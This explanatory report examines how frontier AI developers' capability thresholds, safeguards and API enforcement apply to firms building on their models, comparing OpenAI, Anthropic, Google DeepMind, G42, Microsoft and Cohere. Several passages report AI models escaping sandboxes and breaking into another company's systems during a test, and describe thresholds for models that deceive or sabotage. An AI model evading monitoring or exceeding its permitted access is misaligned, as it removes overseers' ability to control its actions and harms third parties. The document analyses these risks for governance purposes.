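# Can Frontier Developers' Capability Thresholds Be Used by the Firms That Build on Their Models?

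## What a capability threshold contains, and who is downstream

A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which an AI developer believes a model needs stronger safeguards. The companies that train the most capable models, often called frontier developers, publish their thresholds in safety frameworks, test new models against them and announce the results at release. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, uses two levels, High and the more severe Critical, in three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A rating describes the model as OpenAI tested it, but most businesses use the model inside a product, connected to their own data and tools, and sometimes after further training.

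Suppose two firms build products on the same model, which OpenAI has rated High for cybersecurity. One is an insurer whose claims assistant reads accident reports, looks up the policy and drafts a letter for a clerk to check. The other sells security agents, programs that probe a customer's network for weaknesses, try to exploit them and write up what they found. The insurer's product doesn't use the ability behind the rating, while the security company sells that ability, probably improved by its own software. Whether the rating is useful to either firm depends on what OpenAI put into it, which includes much more than a test score.

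### The five parts, in the High level for cybersecurity

A threshold has five parts: the capability described, the threat model, the test conditions, the required safeguards, and whoever decides and is accountable for the result. The cybersecurity levels in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) have all five.

OpenAI classes a model's capability as High if the model "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It can do this either by automating operations from start to finish against "reasonably hardened" targets, or by automating the work of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities that matter in practice. The definition doesn't specify a number of targets, a success rate or a cost per attack, and how well defended a target must be to count as "reasonably hardened" is a matter of judgement.

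The threat model is an account of who could cause which harm with the model, by what route and on what scale. At High, the cybersecurity worry is mainly that automation will raise the volume of existing attacks, which may tip the balance between attackers and defenders. OpenAI adds a second route that needs no attacker. A model that can act alone for long stretches might get past the company's own monitoring and its sandboxes (the sealed environments in which models run code), and OpenAI could then lose track of every other risk. Neither route has much to do with the insurer, which worries about wrongly refused claims and leaked medical files. The first route is closer to the security company's concerns, but the threat model leaves out the risk that the company's agent will break something on a network where a customer has let it in.

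Test conditions matter because a model's score depends heavily on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the most it can do. OpenAI aims to approximate what a determined attacker could extract, so it tests with the strongest system settings, a variant of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, and the best available scaffolding (software that gives the model tools, memory and a plan of work). The effort also depends on the access outsiders will get. If OpenAI intends to release the weights, which are the model's trained parameters, the testing should include fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular task.

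The evidence comes in two forms. Automated tests, which OpenAI calls scalable evaluations, each have a pass mark set in advance. "Deep dives" are slower and include attacks by human experts, laboratory studies and work by outside evaluators. The final determination is a judgement based on all the evidence, so passing a test does not by itself mean that a model has reached the threshold.

Even after all this, OpenAI regards any one-time result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what the model may do in use, because scaffolding keeps improving. This caveat is probably the most important sentence in the framework for the security company, whose business is building better scaffolding. For the insurer, the rating may instead overstate what its assistant can do, because the model was tested with its refusals removed and with hacking tools that the assistant doesn't have.

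Once a model reaches High in cybersecurity, OpenAI requires three sets of safeguards. Security controls serve chiefly to stop theft of the weights. Protections against misuse must be in place before anyone outside the company gets access. Protections against a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its makers did not intend, must be in place before large-scale use inside the company. OpenAI also commits to helping improve cyberdefence. The framework lists three kinds of claim that OpenAI might make about protection against malicious users and then try to support with evidence: that the model refuses and withstands attempts to trick it, that monitoring catches abusers in time, or that the people with access are trustworthy. OpenAI runs these protections itself, and how far they extend to a firm that uses the model through its API depends on the access rules.

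The Safety Advisory Group, an internal body of OpenAI leaders, approves the threat models, reviews separate reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards, and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject it, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Outside experts may test or advise if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and finds someone suitable.

OpenAI applies this procedure to its own releases, which include every new frontier model, agents that advance the frontier, and changes to how an existing model can be used, such as opening it to fine-tuning. OpenAI therefore reassesses a model when it first lets customers fine-tune it, but does not commit to rating each model that customers then produce.

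A footnote in the framework covers modified models, but a downstream firm could easily misread it. Under it, models that OpenAI itself fine-tunes, compresses or distils (trains on the outputs of a larger model) will ordinarily need no additional safety measures if the parent model was below the High threshold, unless there is reason to think capability has risen significantly. That is a sensible working presumption, but it does not apply to a firm retraining a model that is already above the threshold.

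### What High and Critical mean

Across all fields, High means that a model significantly increases existing risks, and Critical means that it poses a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a High model. A Critical model needs them during development too, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

| | High | Critical |
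|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | The model automates whole operations against reasonably defended targets, or automates the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities | With tools, the model finds flaws unknown to the software's makers and builds working attacks on them, at every level of severity, in many well-defended critical systems and with no human help; or, given only a broad goal, it plans and carries out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets |
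| Biology and chemistry | The model gives a novice real help in making a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat; or, connected to laboratory equipment, it takes a regulated or new biological threat through the full cycle of engineering or synthesis with no human help |
| What OpenAI requires | Security controls and protection against misuse, both to its High standard; in cybersecurity, also protection against misalignment | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard |

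A "novice" here is anyone with a basic technical background in the field, which includes a biology graduate but not the general public. OpenAI's benchmark for the new threat at Critical is an agent comparable to those in Class A of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which combine high mortality with easy transmission. The biology definition is counterfactual because it uses 2021 as a baseline. It counts only the help a person gets beyond that year's search engines, textbooks and software, so a model that merely repeats a textbook adds nothing, however alarming the text.

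High and Critical describe different situations more than different points on the same scale. In biology, High involves helping a novice, while Critical involves helping an expert or working without a person at all. In cybersecurity, Critical involves harder targets and no human operator. A firm therefore cannot work out from a High rating how much its own scaffolding would have to add to reach Critical. It would have to test for the Critical conditions directly.

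### How much harm counts

OpenAI has a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, that covers many of the same topics as its Preparedness Framework. It published the document on 28 May 2026 to explain how its practices meet new legal requirements, mainly California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI (2026) said then that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

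OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework* has three tiers instead of two levels. Tier 2 restates High and Tier 3 restates Critical, almost word for word in biology. In cybersecurity, OpenAI makes one addition at Tier 2, naming "small organizations" as those that get a substantial uplift from the model. Tier 1 is below both and covers roughly what a person could find in public sources, with some technical help on known methods. The framework also has exploratory tiers for loss of control, meaning the inability to direct or shut down a model, and a category for harmful manipulation that has no worked-out tiers yet.

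The Preparedness Framework sets a much higher minimum for harm than the Frontier Governance Framework. It counts harm as severe if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or if the economic damage runs into the hundreds of billions of dollars. The Frontier Governance Framework's minimum is more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident. Even if "thousands" means only 2,000 people and "hundreds of billions" only $200 billion, the minimum in the older Preparedness Framework definition is 40 times as high for people and 200 times as high for money.

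An attack that shut down a hospital chain and cost $2 billion would therefore count under the newer document but fall far below the older one's harm threshold. Yet the ability that puts a model in the relevant tier is essentially the same in both, even though the harm figure fell by a factor of two hundred. This suggests that OpenAI did not derive the capability threshold from a calculation of expected damage. The levels look more like a considered judgement, expressed in words, about which abilities are alarming, and the harm figures seem to indicate the kind of event OpenAI has in mind.

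The insurer is unlikely to reach even the lower figure. Ten thousand unfairly refused claims would be a scandal, and possibly a breach of insurance law, but they would not come near 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. OpenAI notes that its wider safety work also addresses lesser harms, but the High and Critical ratings do not measure them.

### Google DeepMind and Anthropic draw the lines differently

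Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In the framework's third version, of September 2025, a Critical Capability Level is the point at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nobody takes countermeasures. That is closer to OpenAI's High threshold than to its Critical one, so a purchaser who compared a Google model with an OpenAI model by label alone would be misled. For misuse, the definition also includes the resulting harm, since the model must give enough help to produce additional expected harm on a severe scale. Google DeepMind's testers run early-warning evaluations with alert points below the level, to leave a margin before the model reaches it.

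Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has moved further from fixed levels. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective from 8 July, pairs each threshold with two sets of measures: those Anthropic plans to take regardless of what its competitors do, and those it recommends for the whole industry but will not promise to follow alone. The industry recommendations mostly call for a "strong argument" from the developer that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely, and leave the choice of controls open. Anthropic's first biological and chemical threshold resembles OpenAI's High threshold, and gives undergraduate science degrees as its example of a basic technical background. The second concerns well-funded teams that could use a model in place of one of the few hundred specialists in the world who can design new weapons of this kind. The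 baseline here is a world with only the best AI models of 2023, whereas the baseline for OpenAI's biology threshold is the tools of 2021.

One of Anthropic's thresholds takes deployment into account and has no counterpart in OpenAI's ratings. It applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have at least a moderate ability to act on their own and to deceive. Anthropic heads the column "capability or usage threshold", and this one depends largely on usage, so an organisation could cause a model to cross it by giving the model more access, without retraining it. The harm in question is sabotage that raises the odds of a global catastrophe. Anthropic expects the threshold to matter first inside AI companies, so neither the insurer nor the security company is near it.

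This flexibility leaves outsiders with less to check. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) assessed the version that introduced the change in February 2026. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, it preferred honesty about constraints to commitments that a company would not keep, but feared that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. It also noted that the new public risk reports still rely largely on self-reporting.

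### Capability and risk

A capability threshold concerns what a model can do. A risk threshold limits how much harm is acceptable, usually by setting a probability and a size of harm. Applying one requires estimating who has access to the model, how many of them would try to cause harm, and how well the safeguards would hold. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, also describes compute thresholds, which use the amount of computing used in training as a rough first filter. Capability thresholds are the most common kind in published frameworks because frontier AI lacks the long record of failures needed to set risk thresholds. Aviation regulators have decades of data on how aircraft fail, so they can set an acceptable rate of catastrophic failure per flight hour. The Forum acknowledges that a capability threshold used alone may miss how people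 will use the system after release, which is what differs between the insurer and the security company.

A rough formula helps to see what drops out. The harm to expect from a product in a year is something like

people with access × share who attempt harm × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success.

A capability test helps estimate the third factor and, to some extent, the fourth, but not the first two. Suppose, with invented figures, that the insurer has 500 clerks on named accounts and that one in 100,000 would try to turn the assistant into a hacking tool in a given year. The insurer would then see 0.005 attempts a year. Suppose also that the security company has 20,000 users and that one in 1,000 would aim an agent at a network they have no right to access. The company would see 20 attempts a year, four thousand times as many, from a model with the same rating. It might cut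 that number sharply by vetting its customers, but the vetting would not change the model's test results.

The success rate also varies between deployments. The insurer's assistant may be unable to run code or reach an outside network, so that even a determined clerk would fail, while the security company has given its agent both abilities.

OpenAI considers risk at a second stage, after finding that a model has crossed a threshold. Its Safety Advisory Group identifies how the proposed release could lead to severe harm, matches safeguards to each route and judges what risk remains. It also weighs how much similar ability other developers already offer. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that a competitor has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, it may relax its own, provided that this does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, that it publicly acknowledges the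 change and that it stays more protective than the competitor. Two releases with the same High rating can therefore have different safeguards. OpenAI assesses its own release, with its own users and monitoring in mind, so someone else has to repeat the assessment for a claims assistant or a security agent built on the model.

### The ratings so far

Three dates mark the main steps.

- **July 2025, biology: High.** OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that operates a browser and other tools, as High. A month earlier the company had outlined its preparations as its models approached the level.
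- **February 2026, cybersecurity: High.** GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, was the first that OpenAI treated as High in this field. Later models, among them GPT-5.6 Sol, received the same rating.
- **September 2026, cybersecurity: Critical.** OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and described it, in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), as its first model to reach this level.

The phrase "treated as" covers cases where OpenAI placed a model above a threshold because it could not rule the ability out, without direct evidence that the model had it. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that the company could not exclude a Critical level for Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that by 1 September, after further tests and expert assessments, the company had concluded that the model met the definition. A downstream firm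 would want to know whether a rating means that the ability was found or only that it was not ruled out, because the second justifies caution but is a poor basis for a sales claim.

The framework behind these ratings is due to change. OpenAI committed to "evolve" it in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, and Axios described the work as a rewrite in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The causes were Astra's results and a breach in which other OpenAI models, during an internal cybersecurity test with reduced safeguards, escaped their isolation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI had no monitoring running on the model that escaped because it had underestimated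 what the model could do. This should concern any firm that relies on the developer's estimate, since OpenAI made the error despite having the weights, the test results and the staff.

OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices at the end of September, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The Critical definition it applied to Astra was almost unchanged from April 2025.

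The 2025 framework sets no safeguards standard for Critical models. It only commits OpenAI to halt development until one exists, and OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In the event, it slowed parts of Astra's training, strengthened its protections and described them in a post two days before release. The protections had to cover malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself, in development and after release. The launch documents, not the framework, describe the protections that come with a Critical rating.

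### Who is downstream

The upstream developer is the organisation that trained the original model, here OpenAI. Everyone who builds on the model or uses it is downstream, in one or more of several roles.

A downstream developer modifies the model, for example by fine-tuning it or adding scaffolding. A deployer puts a model, or a product based on one, to use, whether or not it has changed anything. A cloud host often sits between them and the upstream developer, running the model on its own machines and selling access to it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a set of policy proposals, calls hosts "inference providers" and reserves "deployers" for organisations that serve models or applications to end users, a slightly narrower meaning than the one here. The EU's AI Act places legal duties on "providers" and "deployers", and defines both terms differently from everyday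 usage.

The roles overlap. The insurer is a deployer if it buys the claims assistant ready-made. If it hires a consultancy to fine-tune the model on ten years of old claims, the consultancy becomes a downstream developer and the insurer remains the deployer. The security company is a downstream developer because it builds the agent, and it is also a deployer if it runs the agent for clients. A bank that buys the agent and runs it on its own network is also a deployer, and it may never learn which model the agent uses.

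Their knowledge is just as scattered. OpenAI has the test results and knows how its testers obtained them. A host sees the traffic and can cut off an account, though it may know little about the product generating it. The security company knows what its scaffolding adds, if it has measured it, and the bank knows which systems the agent can reach. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and retrain, so its developer may not even know that the other parties exist.

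## Three firms writing their own frameworks: G42, Microsoft and Cohere

A firm that finds another company's rating a poor fit can write its own thresholds. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to publish policies on how they would assess and manage severe risks from their models. Four more joined later, and by December 2025 twelve companies had published a policy, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023.

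G42, Microsoft and Cohere are three of the twelve firms, and their businesses differ. G42 is an AI company in Abu Dhabi. Microsoft trains its own models, and also hosts OpenAI's models and builds products on them. Cohere sells language models to businesses, which can run them on their own servers.

### G42 follows the labs closely

G42 credited METR and SaferAI, an organisation that specialises in AI risk management, with supporting work on the framework it published in February 2025, but SaferAI's founder says in *The EU Code of Practice* that SaferAI co-wrote it (Campos, 2025). METR had already surveyed the leading labs' policies, so G42's framework very likely resembles them.

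G42's Frontier Capability Thresholds are the points at which a model's abilities require stronger safeguards. It has set two, for biological threats and offensive cybersecurity, and names autonomous operation and advanced manipulation as possible additions.

A model can cross G42's biology threshold in either of two ways. It might enable someone with only introductory biology experience to develop a biological weapon, for example by giving detailed advice or automating parts of the work, or it might help design new weapons that could do substantially more damage. G42 and Magic, a developer of coding models, each combine these abilities in one threshold, while OpenAI splits similar abilities between High and Critical. A customer who learned only that a G42 model had crossed the threshold wouldn't know which of the two abilities it had.

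The wording differs in smaller ways too. OpenAI's definition of a novice can include someone with a biology degree, while G42's covers only people with introductory experience. Under a literal reading, a model that could help a biology graduate but not a first-year student would reach OpenAI's High level but stay below G42's threshold. G42's definition also has no baseline comparable to OpenAI's, which is the tools available in 2021.

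For cybersecurity, G42 refers to a model that could "facilitate cybersecurity threats", and its summary names automated cyberattacks as the concern. OpenAI's High level also indicates how well defended the target must be. This matters because an attack on an unpatched home router is much easier to automate than one on a bank.

G42 ties its thresholds to two scales of safeguards, each with four levels. One covers misuse of a deployed model: basic safeguards at Level 1, real-time monitoring and prompt filtering at Level 2, adversarial testing and phased release at Level 3, and "maximum safety protocols" at Level 4. The other covers theft of the weights. At its lowest level, G42 might release the model openly. Higher levels bring in access controls, then encryption and a rule that several people must approve access. The first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* already combined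 critical capability levels for biosecurity and cybersecurity with a range of possible mitigations.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found that G42 defines its deployment measures against misuse in detail for Levels 1 to 3 but not for Level 4, the highest. OpenAI left a similar gap at its Critical level.

G42's testing commitments also follow those of the labs. It evaluates models throughout their life, and METR lists it among the seven companies that say they will try to bring out a model's full capabilities in tests. Staff must report the results at least every six months to a Frontier AI Governance Board, which consists of the Chief Responsible AI Officer, the heads of responsible AI and technology risk, and the general counsel. G42 went further than OpenAI on outside scrutiny by committing to an annual external audit of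 whether it follows its framework.

### Microsoft as host, customer and developer

Microsoft shared capability thresholds with OpenAI before it had a framework of its own. In a statement for the UK's AI Safety Summit, Microsoft (2023) explained that the two companies had defined the thresholds together, and that a model that reached one had to go through a review before its first release or downstream deployment. A joint Deployment Safety Board, whose processes dated from 2021, carried out these reviews using files in which staff recorded how they had identified, measured and managed the risks. The board reviewed several frontier models this way, including GPT-4.

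Reaching one of these thresholds, unlike reaching High or Critical, led to a review of what the model could do and what protections it needed. Microsoft then separately reviewed the model inside the finished product.

Microsoft's Bing Chat search assistant, which ran partly on GPT-4, shows what the second review added. After testing the model with OpenAI, Microsoft's teams attacked the application itself in many rounds, while other testers looked for harm in ordinary use. Microsoft then added filters and limited the number of exchanges in a session, because long conversations tended to drift. It also measured "groundedness", meaning whether an answer matches the source it relies on. For the insurer with the claims assistant, groundedness is probably more useful than a cybersecurity rating, because the insurer fears errors such as a letter that cites a clause missing from the customer's policy.

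Microsoft now sets its own thresholds in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026). The framework shares a title with OpenAI's newer document but is a separate policy, and it mentions neither OpenAI nor the joint board. It sets four levels (low, medium, high and critical) for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for offensive cyberoperations and for advanced autonomy. Microsoft also tracks loss of control and harmful manipulation but has not yet set levels for them.

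Microsoft tests models in two stages. It first runs general benchmarks of skills such as scientific reasoning, planning and software engineering, which it treats as early signs of dangerous abilities. Only a model that shows frontier performance goes on to a deeper assessment, in which testers may fine-tune it, connect it to tools or run it as a team of agents.

The first stage applies to any model that falls under the frontier provisions of laws such as the EU's AI Act. It also applies to any model, whether Microsoft's or a third party's, that Microsoft fine-tunes with more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If a third party hasn't disclosed its training compute, Microsoft sets the threshold at a third of 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

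That default can be stricter than the ordinary rule. For a model known to have been trained with 10^26 FLOP, Microsoft could use up to 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP for fine-tuning without triggering the test. If the developer had kept the training figure secret, the limit would be 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

Most downstream work falls far below either limit. Fine-tuning a large model on an insurer's old claims would take a tiny fraction of the computing used to train the model originally. The security company's scaffolding involves no training at all, though it may raise the model's hacking ability more than the insurer's fine-tuning would. Microsoft recognises that tools and later training affect what a model can do. It repeats the first-stage test at least every six months for models already in scope, and reassesses a model more deeply after a material change, such as opening it to fine-tuning. But an agent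 that a customer builds doesn't itself trigger either test.

The framework almost certainly does not cover a model that Microsoft hosts but did not train, unless Microsoft retrains it on that scale. Microsoft twice describes the framework as one that "governs first party frontier model development". The clause on fine-tuning third-party models would also be mostly redundant if hosting one were enough. The only wording that suggests otherwise is the reference to "any model" covered by the frontier laws, which could include a hosted model if read in isolation.

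Hosted models instead come under Microsoft's wider responsible AI programme, which applies to everything the company develops or deploys. *Microsoft tightens AI governance as agentic risks rise* (Lagonsin, 2026) reported in September that Microsoft had reorganised the programme's standard around models, platform services and applications. A customer who uses an OpenAI model through Microsoft therefore has OpenAI's rating and the results of Microsoft's general review, but no second rating under Microsoft's thresholds.

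The one-third rule is new and brings some modified models into the framework. Microsoft's first version, from February 2025, covered models that its teams were optimising for frontier capabilities and any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, but had no separate rule for fine-tuned models. It also required the deeper assessment at least every six months, which Microsoft has since relaxed to reassessment after material changes.

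Microsoft and OpenAI both use the ratings "high" and "critical", but define them differently. Microsoft rates a model critical in cyberoperations if it gives a low-skilled person meaningful help in finding and exploiting major vulnerabilities. OpenAI's nearest Critical condition is much stricter, since the model must work without human help. A model that OpenAI rated High for automating the discovery of useful vulnerabilities might well be critical by Microsoft's definition, so a firm that buys from both can't combine their ratings in one column of a risk register.

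The ratings also lead to different decisions. OpenAI may release a High model with safeguards, and its rating stays High. Microsoft rates the model again after adding safeguards and may release it only if the new rating is medium or low. If it can't reduce the risk that far, it pauses development and deployment. Microsoft's final rating describes the model with its safeguards, so a customer who removed or bypassed some of them could no longer rely on that rating.

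Microsoft offers downstream firms useful documentation, which is to summarise the test results and may list tasks that the model reliably fails but would have to complete to be rated high or critical. The security company could run these tasks with its own agent. If the agent succeeded, the company would know that its scaffolding had invalidated Microsoft's reasoning.

### Cohere's case for judging risk in context

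Cohere (2025) argues in its *Secure AI Frontier Model Framework* that a model's risk depends on how the customer deploys it, who can use it and what data it can access, since most models reach people through a company's product. When it launched the framework, Cohere said it was "not focused on speculative risks" but on practical problems that businesses and governments already face.

One of Cohere's four worked examples is a model that summarises CVs for hiring managers. Cohere rates the likelihood of discrimination as high because researchers have documented the problem well, and the severity as high because someone may lose a job. Another example is malicious code. Cohere rates its severity as high to very high but its likelihood in a business as low, because employers usually control what staff do with company systems. Cohere adds that the same model would have a different risk profile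 in a consumer chatbot.

This reasoning accounts for how many people have access and what share of them would try to cause harm, which a capability rating leaves out. It also covers ordinary harms. Cohere's examples are the closest of the three frameworks' to the insurer's worry, since an assistant that wrongly refuses claims from one group of customers is much like one that marks down CVs from one group of job applicants.

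Cohere sets no thresholds for catastrophic misuse. It agrees that long-term risks deserve attention but thinks the research on them is too immature to determine whether a model is safe enough to sell. It argues that studies of biological risk look mainly at access to information, ignore the other steps between information and a weapon, and don't compare language models systematically with other sources such as the internet. It therefore focuses on risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today".

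Cohere considers a new model acceptable for release if tests show no significant regressions from the versions it has already launched. The Chief Scientist makes the final decision, under authority delegated by the chief executive.

But a general model keeps its abilities whatever the customer intends. An employee who is supposed to search company policies can ask for malware instead, and so can an intruder using a stolen account. Cohere's release rule is also poorly suited to catching this problem, because a new version that was twice as good at breaking into networks but no worse on bias or harmful content would show no regression.

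Cohere has only a partial answer. Where it can see how customers use a model, it watches for malicious prompts and cuts off abusive accounts. In private deployments it has no access to the customer's data or systems, so it works with customers to make sure they know that monitoring is their responsibility. These measures may reduce the chance that someone uses a dangerous ability, but they don't reveal whether the model has one. An intruder could also switch off the customer's monitoring.

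Cohere made its argument from weak evidence in February 2025, before OpenAI treated any model as High for biology or cybersecurity. Its criticism of the biology studies may still hold. But autonomous hacking is hard to call speculative now that OpenAI's models have broken into Hugging Face during a test, and it arguably meets Cohere's own standard of an observable risk. Cohere now has reason to check whether its own models can do the same, though the incident doesn't show that they can.

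European rules may eventually require Cohere to write the kind of capability thresholds it declined to write. In July, Cohere (2026) said that it had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. The code requires measurable risk tiers, defined by capability, for models in the EU's systemic-risk class, so this requirement would apply to Cohere if one of its models entered that class.

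### A cheaper start for developers behind the frontier

A company with weaker models has a simpler defence available, which is to show that they are too weak to be dangerous. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template that any developer can adapt, turns this defence into a procedure. A developer may treat its model as safe from catastrophic risk as long as three conditions hold:

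- The model scores below set marks on general benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming, which places it behind the leading models of, for example, early 2024.
- It scores below further marks on inexpensive tests related to dangerous abilities, such as questions about laboratory protocols or the detection of software vulnerabilities.
- The developer has not trained it specially on chemical or biological data, such as genetic sequences.

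If any condition fails, the full framework applies. The developer then sets thresholds for hazardous capabilities, tries hard to elicit those capabilities in testing, and halts development or deployment if it can neither rule out a capability nor put the required safeguards in place. It repeats this work at least every six months and whenever it trains a model with four times the effective compute of the last one it tested.

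METR leaves the marks blank but supplies reference scores. On ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice test about laboratory protocols, human experts scored 79%, OpenAI's o1-preview 73.1% and the older GPT-4o 57.4%. A cautious developer might set its mark at 50%, which even GPT-4o would exceed. The developer would then need more than cheap tests to assess a model that scored 51%, but that score wouldn't show that the model could help make a weapon.

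This would suit a firm that trains modest models from scratch, and Cohere could have used something like it to support its position with evidence. It helps much less if a firm builds on someone else's frontier model, because the parent model would almost certainly exceed the marks before the firm changed anything. The firm would then have to begin with the full framework.

METR sometimes allows a developer to argue that its model lacks an ability by comparing the model's general capabilities with those of another model that has already been tested. A firm could use its supplier's results this way if the supplier had ruled out the ability and the firm's own changes had added little. The comparison doesn't help in a field where the parent model is already rated High.

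### How the three frameworks scored

METR's survey checked policies for nine common elements, including capability thresholds, elicitation and conditions for halting development. It found all nine in G42's and Microsoft's frameworks and four in Cohere's: security for model weights, deployment safeguards, accountability and a process for updates.

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI judged how fully each company had addressed such matters. They drew up 65 weighted criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each of the twelve frameworks on every criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100% (the highest possible standard). One researcher first assessed three of the four dimensions, and another assessed the fourth, governance. Two more then reviewed all the scores.

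| | Overall | Risk identification | Analysis and evaluation | Risk treatment | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| G42 | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% |
| Median of twelve | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |

The benchmark is deliberately demanding. Anthropic led with 34%, and a framework that combined the best answer from any company on each criterion would reach only 54%. The scores measure what companies wrote down, so, as the researchers acknowledge, a firm could earn credit for a threshold set far too high or lose it for good practices it never published.

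G42's third place calls for some caution because, as the study discloses, SaferAI helped write G42's framework. People who design a marking scheme probably know how to write a document that scores well on it. Much of G42's result comes from its governance score. Across the other three dimensions it averages about 20%, behind Google DeepMind and Meta at about 23% each. The governance score does rest on specific commitments, including the risk committee and the annual external audit.

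Microsoft's scores predate the February 2026 revision of its framework, which added a description of how it models risks and might raise its 7% score for risk identification. Cohere came last partly because the study's criteria include the catastrophic-risk thresholds that Cohere rejects. But it scored highest of the twelve firms on prioritising risks by severity and probability, the criterion closest to its own argument.

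### What each firm took over

G42 and Microsoft adopted most of the structure of the leading labs' frameworks. Cohere also published a framework, but it replaced much of the content.

| Part of a threshold | G42 | Microsoft | Cohere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability described | Taken over, with two of OpenAI's biology levels merged | Labels taken over, definitions changed | Left empty for catastrophic misuse |
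| Threat model | Taken over in outline, without published routes to harm | Taken over in outline; detailed risk models stay internal | Changed to everyday business harms, rated by likelihood and severity |
| Test conditions | Taken over | Taken over, with a cheaper first stage and a rule for heavy fine-tuning | Changed to a comparison with earlier Cohere models |
| Required safeguards | Taken over as two four-step scales, with little detail at the top for misuse | Changed: safeguards must bring the rating down to medium or low | Changed: filters, monitoring and customer settings, with no link to a capability level |
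| Who decides and answers | Changed: a board of four officers, with annual outside audits | Changed: senior executives, with internal audit and board oversight | Changed: the Chief Scientist, with further tests by customers if they wish |

Because the box in Cohere's column is empty, a bank running a Cohere model on its own servers has no rating to start from if it wants to know whether the model could help an intruder attack its network. The bank can get Cohere's help with additional tests, but it would have to choose both the test and the pass mark itself.

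## How OpenAI's High and Critical ratings reach firms that use its API

A firm that uses OpenAI's API sends its software's requests to a model that OpenAI has rated. OpenAI screens the requests as they arrive and can stop answering them, which puts the firm in almost the opposite position to the bank with its private Cohere model. A High or Critical rating may therefore affect the insurer and the security company even if nobody at either firm has read the Preparedness Framework.

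### From the rating to an error message

A High rating requires safeguards, which OpenAI provides partly by monitoring its customers' traffic. By late November 2026, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a page of its developer documentation, listed two specialised security models, GPT-5.6 Cyber as High and GPT-6 Cyber as Critical. The extra automated safeguards cover every model in the API with either rating, including general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol (High) and GPT-6 Astra (Critical). If the insurer chose Astra because it drafts clear letters, its clerks' traffic would still be subject to the cybersecurity monitoring.

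For most customers the process runs like this:

1. Automated systems scan the customer's requests for signs of suspicious cybersecurity activity.
2. With some models, a doubtful request has to wait while a further check runs. The answer then arrives late, or the user sees a notice that the content can't be shown.
3. If the suspicious activity exceeds certain limits, OpenAI may temporarily revoke access to the model. Requests then fail with the error code "cyber_policy".
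4. OpenAI reviews the activity. A customer who thinks the decision was wrong, and can't wait for a seven-day period to end, can appeal to the support team.

OpenAI doesn't publish the limits, so a firm can't tell how close its users are to one. According to OpenAI's help pages, after a high volume of risky requests the further check may temporarily run on everything the account sends to GPT-5.6 Sol or Terra, including requests unrelated to security. If the insurer's IT department spent a morning testing the company firewall, the claims letters might be slow that afternoon. OpenAI adds that a safety notice doesn't by itself mean a customer has broken the rules.

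A rating can also change a product's behaviour without producing an error. OpenAI has trained Astra so that it can refuse a broader range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk. Earlier in 2026, when OpenAI first treated a model as High for cybersecurity, it instead sent high-risk traffic from Codex, its coding agent, to the weaker GPT-5.2 rather than GPT-5.3-Codex, according to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*. The API logs showed which model had answered, but a firm that didn't check them could have spent days looking for a fault in its own software.

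Biology and chemistry have their own enforcement rules, which are older than the cybersecurity rules and in one respect harsher. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes the process, which was introduced with GPT-5. OpenAI sorts requests by risk, and if a customer repeatedly reaches the high level, it returns an error and sends a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for seven days, the whole organisation loses access to the model. A firm therefore has about a week to stop the requests before it is cut off, whereas under the cybersecurity rules the seven days appear to be how long the cut-off lasts. If OpenAI is highly confident that an individual user has committed a violation, it blocks that user completely and says it currently has no way to reverse the block.

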